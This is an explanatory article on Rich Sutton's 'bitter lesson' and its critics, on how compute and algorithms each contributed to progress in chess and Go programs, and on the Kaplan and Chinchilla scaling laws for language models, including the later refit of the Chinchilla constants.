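# The bitter lesson and the future of AI scaling: will more compute keep paying off, and how much can better algorithms still add?

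## What the bitter lesson claims, and what a forecast needs besides it

The bitter lesson is the thesis that, in the history of artificial intelligence (AI) research, general methods that find solutions for themselves and improve with more computing power have in the long run outperformed methods into which researchers built their own knowledge of a problem. The name comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward instead of by imitating examples).

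People often cite the essay when they argue about whether AI companies can keep making their systems more capable by using more compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. But Sutton wrote mainly about the past, and a forecast needs premises beyond the history he describes.

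### The argument of the essay

Sutton starts from four observations. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but in the long run it stops improving and even holds back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. The lesson is bitter because the winning approach is usually not the one researchers in the field wanted to win.

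His cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored a speech recognition competition in the 1970s. Some entrants drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, statistical models that infer an unseen sequence (the words) from an observed one (the sound), and these did much more computation. The statistical entrants won. Decades later, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, improved on hidden Markov models with even less human knowledge and more computation. Computer vision similarly moved from programs that looked for edges and other hand-chosen features to neural networks that learn their own features.

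A program searches when it examines many possible moves or solutions and keeps the best. It learns when it adjusts itself using data or its own experience, for instance by playing against itself. Sutton singles out search and learning because both can use very large amounts of computation. With more of it, a program can look further ahead or train for longer without anyone discovering a new fact about chess or phonemes. A faster computer can apply a hand-written rule about phonemes more quickly, but it doesn't improve the rule.

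Sutton attributes the pattern ultimately to the falling cost of computation. He appeals to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, and generalises it to an exponential fall in the price of computing. Researchers mostly work as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better. That assumption is nearly true over a single project. But if the price halves every two years, the same budget buys twice as much computation after two years and 32 times as much after ten. By then, a method that can't use the extra computation will perform poorly compared with one that can.

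Sutton concludes from this that the contents of minds, including our simple ideas about space, objects, other agents and symmetries, are too complex for researchers to write down. He therefore advises researchers to build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". He would leave out what people have already discovered, because including it makes it harder to see how discovery works.

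### Three propositions that readers run together

Readers who treat the essay as a forecast usually combine three propositions:

- General methods beat hand-built ones over time.
- The method in use now will keep improving as it gets more compute.
- Compute will keep growing.

Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026*, a recent example, moves from Sutton's history to defining scaling as training larger models on more data with more compute, which describes one particular method. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) links the popular slogan "Scale Is All You Need" to a misinterpretation of Sutton's essay, and leaves open whether Sutton or his readers were at fault.

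Sutton argues only that general methods are ultimately superior. His evidence is that events followed the same order in four fields, which is suggestive, though he chose the fields and the history is short. Li (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, reports a similar objection from the reinforcement learning theorist Csaba Szepesvári, who calls it a fallacy to conclude that more data and less structure wins. Szepesvári thinks the real bitter lesson is that nobody can predict what will work, so the field should pursue a variety of approaches. Michael Nielsen, in notes he describes as those of an interested outsider, observes that "ultimately" could mean five years, twenty or a hundred. Sutton's claim may therefore well be true and still give no guidance on what to build in the next decade.

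Sutton assumes that compute will keep growing, but he gives no argument that its price will keep falling. The compute a developer can use also depends on the budget, since it equals the budget divided by the price. It can grow for a while at a constant price if budgets rise, and it can stagnate despite a falling price if budgets shrink.

Sutton's essay gives the least support to the claim that the current method will keep improving, although a forecast depends on that claim most. The closest he comes is saying that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily". But these are broad classes of technique, and a class can keep improving with more compute even after a particular method within it stops. In his own speech recognition example, hidden Markov models were the general, computation-heavy method that won in the 1970s, and deep learning later displaced them. Someone who had read the lesson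 as a reason to keep putting more compute into hidden Markov models would have made the wrong investment, even though the general principle was right. Whether today's language models resemble hidden Markov models in this respect is an empirical question that the essay's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, cannot settle.

### Compute and algorithms are not the two sides

Sutton's essay contrasts two ways researchers can spend their time, which are building in knowledge of the domain and finding ways to exploit computation. It is often summarized less accurately as a contrast between compute and algorithms. Sutton grants that the two uses of time need not conflict, but he thinks they tend to in practice because time spent on one is not spent on the other, people become committed to their approach, and hand-built knowledge complicates a method until it can no longer take advantage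 of more computation.

Much algorithmic research belongs to the second use. People had to invent learning by self-play and work out how to train deep networks. Sutton's account of speech recognition gives two conditions for success: massive computation became available, "and a means was found to put it to good use". Andy Kitchen made a similar point in a reply called "A Meta Lesson". *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) summarises his point as being that systems need human ingenuity as well as massive compute to learn better ways of learning. The bitter lesson is therefore an argument for ingenuity about how a machine might find the answer, and the only kind of ingenuity it rules out is writing down the answer's content.

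The boundary between general methods and built-in knowledge is not always clear. A convolutional neural network applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so it can recognise a cat in the corner as readily as in the centre. Sutton cites convolution as a success for general methods, but he also lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, and treating every position alike is a symmetry. His essay contains no rule for deciding such cases. A reasonable test is to measure whether a built-in idea keeps its advantage as compute grows.

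### The early objections

The roboticist Rodney Brooks also opened with convolution in *A Better Lesson* (2019), a reply to Sutton published within a week. He argues that human design is still part of AI but has moved elsewhere. People designed convolution, and making a network learn the same property from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose each network's architecture and training method, and they make the training data. Brooks cites a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A human driver knows that stop signs are red, but the network had no built-in means of recovering an object's true colour under varying light. Enough labelled images could teach it this, but Brooks thinks collecting and labelling them would build in knowledge just as much as programming a colour stage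 by hand. He concludes that we have to count everything a solution requires, including all the human ingenuity that went into it.

This is right as a description, and Sutton need not deny it. The best reply is that it matters which part of a system people design, because an architecture can serve many tasks, while a rule about the colour of road signs serves one. Built-in knowledge should rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, as a commenter on Brooks's post put it. The commenter also noted that learned image filters had beaten hand-designed ones.

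The reply is weaker for data, since somebody has to produce the examples, often anew for each task. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, develops this point for large language models (LLMs). Sutton's warning concerns the knowledge of the researchers who build a system, so it does not cover the knowledge in handmade training material. In a 2025 interview quoted by Rogers (2026), Sutton called language models a way of using massive computation and also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Their success is therefore ambiguous evidence for the bitter lesson.

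The machine-learning researcher Max Welling focused on data in his April 2019 reply, "Do We Still Need Models or Just More Data and Compute?". In Go, the rules provide a perfect simulator, so a program can use more compute to generate more practice games. A hospital with a few hundred patients who have a rare disease has no such simulator. More compute only lets a model train more on the same records, and beyond some point the model memorises them. The designer has to make up for the missing data with assumptions about how the world works. Li also reports a related argument made in 2019 by Leslie Kaelbling, who works on robot learning. She argued that when data and computation are not free, fairly general built-in structure helps a system learn from fewer examples.

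Sutton's side has a partial answer. People can build simulators and collect more data, and a method that extracts more from the same data can itself be general. But this does not cover every field. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, in which researchers calculate the behaviour of particles on a grid of points in space and time. Some problems there are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become tractable once researchers build the known symmetries into the network. Danilo Rezende of the AI company DeepMind added that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. This seems the most useful restriction anyone has proposed, and by this standard the lesson applies to human language. Physics remains contested, and *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026), on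 networks that predict the forces between atoms, still treats the choice between built-in physics and scale as open.

Nielsen thinks hybrids often do best. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second at its peak, but it judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. Nielsen guesses, while saying he has no evidence, that a purely self-taught program would have lost to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. He also mentions factoring large whole numbers, a problem outside AI where human insight into algorithms has brought more progress than Moore's law. Sutton could reply that hybrids are a temporary stage, and later self-taught game programs support him. But a company that must choose a method this year may care only about what works best now.

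The last early objection is that compute may not keep getting cheaper as quickly as it had. Brooks reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. Dennard scaling, the pattern in which smaller transistors also used less power, had broken down around 2006, so more performance now meant more electricity. He wrote that a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for its computing, compared with 20 for a human brain.

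Nielsen agreed that Moore's law was weakening, and that the bitter lesson would weaken with it, but he guessed that computation per unit of cost might still improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades, through specialised chips, three-dimensional circuits and further manufacturing gains. That guess is generous, because a factor of a million is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months for thirty years, which is not much of a slowdown. He also made the safer point that organisations then spending a few thousand dollars to train a network might come to spend many millions. Higher spending can replace falling prices for some years, but not indefinitely, because there is a limit to what investors and customers will pay.

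### Measuring the two contributions

To test whether a language-modeling method keeps improving, researchers usually measure the model's loss, which is its prediction error on text, so lower is better. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If it gave the piece that came next a probability *p*, the loss at that point is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over the whole text. Raising that probability from one quarter to one half lowers the loss at that point from about 1.39 to 0.69.

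A scaling law is a formula that gives a model's loss as a function of its size, data and compute. Researchers train models of different sizes, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to models that nobody has trained yet. Such a curve is directly relevant to the proposition that Sutton left unproven. But it applies to only one method, and it predicts loss rather than usefulness.

The compute efficiency gain of a better algorithm is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If an old method needs 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10²¹, the gain is 3. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by this gain, always relative to a reference method. If a developer trained its last model with the old method on 10²¹ FLOP, and now doubles the compute and adopts the new method, it has 2 × 3 = 6 times the effective compute. The new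 model should perform about as well as the old method would have on 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Someone who knew only that compute had doubled would attribute far too much of the improvement to the extra compute.

The multiplication is accurate only if the gain of 3, which was measured at one scale, still holds at the doubled compute. Some improvements are scale-invariant, meaning that their gain is the same at every amount of compute, while the gain from scale-dependent improvements changes with compute. Effective compute would have grown eightfold if the gain had risen to 4 at the doubled compute, and fourfold if it had fallen to 2.

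Sutton's thesis can be stated in these terms. Hand-built knowledge has a gain above one at small scale, but the gain shrinks as compute grows and drops below one where the knowledge hinders the system. The methods he favours have a gain that rises with compute. There is no single correct way to divide the credit for such a method between the algorithm and the hardware, because adding hardware makes the algorithm more valuable.

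## Chess and Go: how much came from computing power and how much from better programs

Chess is the best documented of Sutton's cases. Records of chess programs go back to 1957, and people can still run old programs on new computers, or new programs on old ones, to see how much the hardware adds. The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 10^(*d*/400) points for each point the opponent scores, with a draw counting as half a point for each player. A lead of 100 Elo means the stronger player should score about 64% of the points, and a lead of 400 about 91%.

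### Deep Blue

A classical chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then uses an evaluation function to score each position it reaches. With ten legal moves per turn, there are 10,000 possible lines after four turns and a million after six. Alpha-beta search, the standard method, saves work by skipping lines that cannot change the choice of move.

IBM's Deep Blue ran such a search on 30 linked computers, each with 16 purpose-built chess chips. According to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The 480 chips together could in principle have examined about a billion positions a second, roughly five times what the whole machine achieved.

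Sutton describes the 1997 match against Kasparov as a win for massive search over researchers who preferred human understanding of chess. But Deep Blue's designers wrote in their slides for the Hot Chips conference that "Chip speed is secondary". They wanted the chip to contain every evaluation term they could find in chess books, plus extra terms for each known weakness of computer players. People chose these terms and tuned their weights. Sutton acknowledges that learning, the other general method he favors, played little part.

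### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go was harder for this approach. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go, and nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that the necessary knowledge had to come from machine learning, first from databases of past games (AlphaGo) and later from self-play (AlphaGo Zero).

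Go programs gained a better search method in 2006, when researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and runs most of its simulations on the promising ones. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined it with neural networks and beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in 2016. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) estimate that the AlphaGo that played Lee had roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. They had to guess how many older processors equal one modern chip, and they say the true factor may be much larger.

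AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe a training loop that starts from a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network outputs a probability *p* for each move and a value *v*, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The program then searches from that position, favouring moves that have a high *p*, have led to good values, and have seldom been tried. The share of visits each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, *π*, which is usually better than *p* because the search has evaluated later positions.

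When the game ends with result *z*, training changes the network so as to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over the moves (a further small term keeps the parameters from growing too large). The first part pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's guesses towards the moves that the search preferred. The next search then starts from better guesses, and produces better games to learn from.

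This took a lot of compute. DeepMind used 5,000 of its first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to generate games and 64 newer ones to train on them. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that the chess run produced about 44 million games in nine hours. One first-generation TPU would have taken about five years to generate that many.

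In the first match against Stockfish, then a leading hand-built engine, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. According to chess24, critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory and couldn't manage its time because it was given a fixed minute per move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) responded in *AlphaZero* with 1,000 games at three hours a side plus 15 seconds a move, with Stockfish running on the processor configuration it had used in its world championship. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It scored 57% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of only about 50 Elo, although frequent draws compress the Elo scale at this level.

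AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. These counts are a poor measure of compute, because AlphaZero's network did far more arithmetic per position and ran on four TPUs in addition to the 44 processor cores that each side used. DeepMind had also moved much of the calculation from the game into training. AlphaZero's search was still more selective. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that AlphaZero stayed ahead when Stockfish had up to ten times as much time, and that Stockfish took the lead only when it had thirty times as much.

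Two further results support Sutton's argument. In the 2017 tests, AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, as one would expect of a general method that makes good use of compute. AlphaZero also won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero without using that program's built-in knowledge that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected. The two programs differed in other ways too, so the result shows only that this knowledge was unnecessary.

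### Stockfish with a learned evaluation

In August 2020, after AlphaZero's win, Stockfish's developers added a neural network to their hand-built program. The network, called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), was an alternative to the old evaluation, which added up weighted scores for concepts that experts had defined, such as king safety and pawn structure. The network learns from millions of positions that a moderately deep search has already scored. Most of its calculation stays valid after a typical move, so the program recomputes only the part that has changed. This makes the network fast enough to run on ordinary processors inside an alpha-beta search.

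Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 92.8 Elo over the old evaluation in 60,000 games on one processor thread, and 89.5 Elo in 40,000 longer games on eight threads. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the new version searched only about half as many positions per second, so the better evaluation of each position more than made up for the lost speed.

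Later that month the developers restricted the network to positions with fairly balanced material and used the handwritten evaluation for the rest, which made the program faster and added about 20 Elo, according to *Stockfish NNUE*. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put the complete release about 130 Elo above its predecessor. Stockfish 13 added at least 35 more, with faster code, better search rules and a network retrained on billions of positions. In 2021 the developers worked on Stockfish 14 with the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an engine in the style of AlphaZero, and put the result at least 400 Elo above Stockfish 7, from 2016.

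According to Thompson and colleagues, the best chess program in July 2021 was Stockfish 13, with a rating of 3547. Stockfish 13 is a hybrid of learned evaluation and hand-designed search, and it led the purely learned engines four years after AlphaZero appeared, though a ranking from 2021 doesn't show which design is strongest today. Sutton was right about evaluation, where a small network beat decades of expert work almost at once. He was less clearly right about search. Stockfish's developers had refined many rules for discarding lines early, and these remained valuable alongside the learned evaluation. Some of the rules depend on facts about chess, such as that passing, if it were allowed, would almost always be worse than the best move.

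### Attempts to divide the credit

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, subtracted hardware's estimated contribution from the overall rise in ratings. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades, and she judged the evidence consistent with hardware causing about half of that gain. Go programs had gained about one stone (one unit of the head start given to a weaker player) a year over three decades, again with about half from hardware.

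Grace stresses that the chess estimates are very noisy. In the 1970s, versions of the program Belle that searched to different depths played each other, and each extra level of search added about 200 Elo, up to a rating of 2,000. Searching one level deeper takes roughly six times the speed, so the gain was about 77 Elo per doubling of speed. A comparison based on ratings lists from around 2008 gave only 0 to 30 Elo per doubling of processor speed. The organisers of the Swedish rating list switched to much faster computers in 2008, just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, so the list alone cannot show which of the two caused the jump in ratings.

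Thompson and colleagues instead used linear regression to relate Elo ratings to the logarithm of computing power, with 31 observations for chess from 1957 to 2019 and 104 for Go since 1990. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go.

The 88% includes some of the effect of better programming methods, because these improved over the same decades and a regression on computing power alone attributes to compute whatever rose alongside it. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use the extra power. In an appendix, they relate changes in ratings to changes in computing power, which removes the shared trend. The chess estimate then falls to 93 Elo per tenfold increase, and computing power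 accounts for only 3% of the variation. The relationship is stronger in Go under the same test, at 209 Elo and 24%. They note that the test is harsh because designers may need years to exploit new hardware.

They also measured chess computing power in positions per second, which depends on the program as well as the machine. By that measure, adding NNUE halved Stockfish's computing power on the same computer, and AlphaZero had a thousandth as much computing power as its opponent.

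Running one program on different amounts of hardware avoids most of these problems. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home computer became about eight times faster over that period. Eight times the compute gave the old program 189 Elo, but it needed about 32 times the compute to match the new one. The total gap between the programs was 379 Elo on a public list covering many engines and 631 when Stockfish versions played only each other. According to the same post, this difference suggests that self-testing inflates ratings. Compute therefore explains 30 to 50% of the progress, and software explains the rest.

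The new program's compute efficiency gain, as defined in the previous section, was 32, or five doublings of effective compute. Hardware contributed three doublings over the same eight years. This is the best evidence of the three on how much hardware and software each contributed, but it covers one family of programs over a short period.

Even this experiment cannot fully separate computing power from better programs, because developers use computers to improve their programs. Stockfish 13 contains a network trained on billions of positions, and the experiment counts all the compute behind that network as software. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* raises the same problem for opening books, endgame tables and learned rules, and proposes matches between old and new engines at several levels of compute. If the new engine's lead shrinks on weak hardware,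 part of its progress came from adapting to stronger machines. Thompson and colleagues cite a result that a modern chess program could have reached Kasparov's level on a single 1994 home computer. This shows how much the software improved, but programmers in 1994 could hardly have written that program without the later computers used to develop it.

### What a doubling of compute buys

At 242 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, a doubling adds 242 × log₁₀ 2, or about 73 Elo. Gaining the same amount every year from compute alone therefore requires exponential growth in compute. A team that wants to gain 50 Elo a year needs 10^(50/242), or about 1.61, times as much compute each year as the year before. After ten years it has gained 500 Elo and uses about 116 times as much compute as at the start. After twenty years it has gained 1,000 Elo and uses about 13,600 times as much.

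The other estimates give the same shape with different numbers:

| Estimate | Elo per doubling | Compute needed for 500 Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue team's planning rule, cited by Thompson and colleagues | 60 | 320 times |
| Chess regression, Thompson and colleagues | 73 | 120 times |
| Chess regression on changes, Thompson and colleagues | 28 | 240,000 times |
| Go regression, Thompson and colleagues | 74 | 110 times |
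| Stockfish 3 with eight times the compute, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* | 63 | 250 times |

The last column assumes that every doubling adds the same amount, which probably overstates the gains from later ones. Grace found that gains in chess shrank once programs passed about 2,000 Elo, and that in Go successive doublings added less and less.

How steep the returns look also depends on the scale used to measure them. Elo is logarithmic, so if each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, it multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor. A gain of 242 Elo from ten times the compute makes those odds about four times as good. Language models show diminishing returns too, but their loss is a different scale, and nobody can convert Elo per doubling into a forecast for them.

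### What does not carry over from games

AlphaZero's designers gave it the exact rules, so its search could always compute which position would follow a move. Few practical problems have such exact rules. A program that plans a business negotiation has to guess how the other side will react, and a deeper search may only compound its errors.

The rules also gave AlphaZero a simulator, which the hospital in Welling's example lacks. AlphaZero needed only compute to generate practice games, and because it played against itself, its opponent improved at the same rate.

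Finally, each game ended in a win, a draw or a loss, so nobody had to judge how good the play had been. Grace warns that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones that people also care about, particularly when developers use the measure to guide their work. The success in games was also narrow in that DeepMind used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each. Silver and colleagues wrote in 2018 that AI systems often failed when a task changed even slightly.

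## The language-model scaling laws: what ten times more compute buys

Scaling laws measure how much language models improve with more compute, as Elo per doubling does for chess programs, but developers use them mainly for prediction. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) cite Sutton for the lesson that more compute and data steadily improve models, and write that scaling laws "partially quantified" it.

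The laws in this section describe pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, about three quarters of an English word. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

### Kaplan's power laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most were transformers, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. The loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as the other two did not limit performance. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount.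 The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplied the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, a fall of 11%.

Design details mattered much less than size. When Kaplan and colleagues changed a network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent.

These exponents are small. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the law's influence instead to the many orders of magnitude over which it held (eight for compute), which made such forecasts possible.

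The paper also found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Model size gets the larger share because larger models learn more from each token, even though, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the loss falls faster with data than with parameters. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

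### The Chinchilla correction

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were too large for their compute budgets. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best balance between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large is trained on too little text. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results. They estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 with the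 three methods, compared with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. Model size and data should therefore grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all models, regardless of how much text they were trained on. A model measured partway through such a run performs worse than one that has finished a shorter run with its learning rate fully lowered, and this distorted the comparison between model size and training length. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small.

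Later work found another cause in how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the difference between the two laws by counting that table or leaving it out. The table holds most of a small model's parameters. One of Kaplan's smallest models has about 0.4 million parameters without the table and 6.8 million with it, while the table adds only about 5% to a model with 1.5 billion. From the smaller model to the larger, size grows about 3,750-fold by Kaplan's count and 230-fold by the full count.

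To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model with Gopher's compute budget, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. This model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It answered 67.6% of the questions correctly in MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine they had used to locate the valleys, so they were forecasting well beyond those runs. However, the test compared only one pair of models, and Chinchilla used a slightly different optimiser (the rule that turns prediction errors into changes of the parameters).

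The correction is an algorithmic improvement, since it lowered the loss without extra compute. Developers still have good reason to train models smaller than it recommends, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Kaplan and colleagues had already calculated that a model 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size needs only about 20% more training compute to reach the same loss.

### How the loss falls with compute

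Hoffmann's third method used the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

- L is the loss per token after training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss. Many sentences can continue in several ways, so even a perfect model would sometimes give the actual next token a low probability.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. A sets its size and α how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
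- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, and B and β play the same parts in it.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The formula's last two terms together make up the reducible loss, the part a developer can still remove.

Compute enters through the cost of training. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters costs about twice as much again. Training therefore takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP. With C fixed, a model 1% larger has to make do with about 1% less text. At the best balance this swap changes nothing, because the gain from the extra parameters equals the loss from the missing text:

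α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The two terms thus keep a constant ratio at every budget, and have to shrink at the same rate. If N grows as C^a, then D grows as C^(1−a). The first term then falls as C^(−αa) and the second as C^(−β(1−a)). Setting these rates equal gives a = β/(α + β), and the reducible loss falls as C^(−γ), where

γ = αβ/(α + β).

With the published exponents, γ = 0.34 × 0.28/0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or about 0.70, a cut of about 30%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times the compute.

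These constants contain an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure and fitted the same formula again. Their fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter. The original fit implied about 70, which conflicted with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. It also matched the points poorly, and its error margins were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the original authors confirmed that the main cause was the fitting program stopping too early, because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error.

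| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| γ | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 90 times | 49 times |
| Reducible loss of a model like Chinchilla | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The compute needed to halve the reducible loss depends heavily on the exponents α and β. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate a standard error of about 0.02 for each. Raising both exponents by that much lowers the refit's compute multiplier from 49 to about 40, and lowering both raises it to about 60.

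Reducible loss falls faster on the refit than on the original fit, but there is less of it because the irreducible loss, E, is higher. Starting from Chinchilla, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.07 on the original fit and 0.05 on the refit. On the refit, the total loss falls from 1.97 to 1.92, which raises the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens from about 13.9% to 14.6%.

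### Newer estimates

Work since 2025 has mostly confirmed the general pattern but disagrees about the exponents and the formula. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares other kinds of language model with an ordinary next-token predictor. The predictor's loss and best size again followed approximate power laws. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) collects exponents from earlier studies. Two of these imply that loss scales as compute to the power −0.048, almost exactly what Kaplan's team found.

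Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 and the γ of 0.154 describe different quantities. Kaplan's law has no irreducible-loss term E, so its exponent applies to the whole loss, while γ applies only to the reducible part. At a loss of 2.5, the original Chinchilla fit counts about a third of the loss as reducible, so the whole loss falls with an exponent of about a third of 0.154, or 0.05. At Chinchilla's loss, the same calculation gives about 0.02. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily make an exponent look less than half as large as it is.

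They also criticise the Chinchilla formula, which is useful for finding the best balance between model size and data but has little theoretical support. In their experiments, it often fitted worse than separate curves for each model size and each amount of data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a replacement that combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan's formula links model size and data. On one large set of training runs, its error in extrapolating to larger models was 0.47, against 1.48 for the Chinchilla formula. In the most distant extrapolation, the two errors were nearly equal, at 2.32 and 2.46. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) also cites a paper from the same year on systematic biases in the valley method.

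There is no settled explanation of what determines the exponents. A popular theory is that they come from power laws in language, such as the way word frequencies fall off from common words to rare ones. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on random walks through a random network of points. These data contain no power law, but the loss still followed one. When they trained on progressively simpler imitations of English, the exponent for model size changed steadily and the exponent for data stayed near 0.5, well above the 0.28 and 0.37 of the two Chinchilla fits. The exponents therefore depend on the data and on the fitting method, and it may be possible to improve them. The gain from any improvement would grow with every further increase in compute.

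### Why the curve may not continue

One weakness is that the experiments used far less compute than the largest models. The largest of Hoffmann's nine budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵, nearly 7,000 times as much, according to an estimate quoted in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Even within their own range, Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in the trend, and they got three different projections when they fitted the smallest, middle and largest runs separately.

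Kaplan and colleagues calculated where their own scaling laws had to fail. They recommended adding so little text as compute grew that the loss predicted by their compute law would eventually fall below the minimum allowed by their data law. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that transformers might have extracted all the reliable information in text by then. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but Gopher's training compute came close to it within two years. GPT-4 was trained with well over that amount and was a far better model, so the conjecture was probably wrong, at least about where the limit lies.

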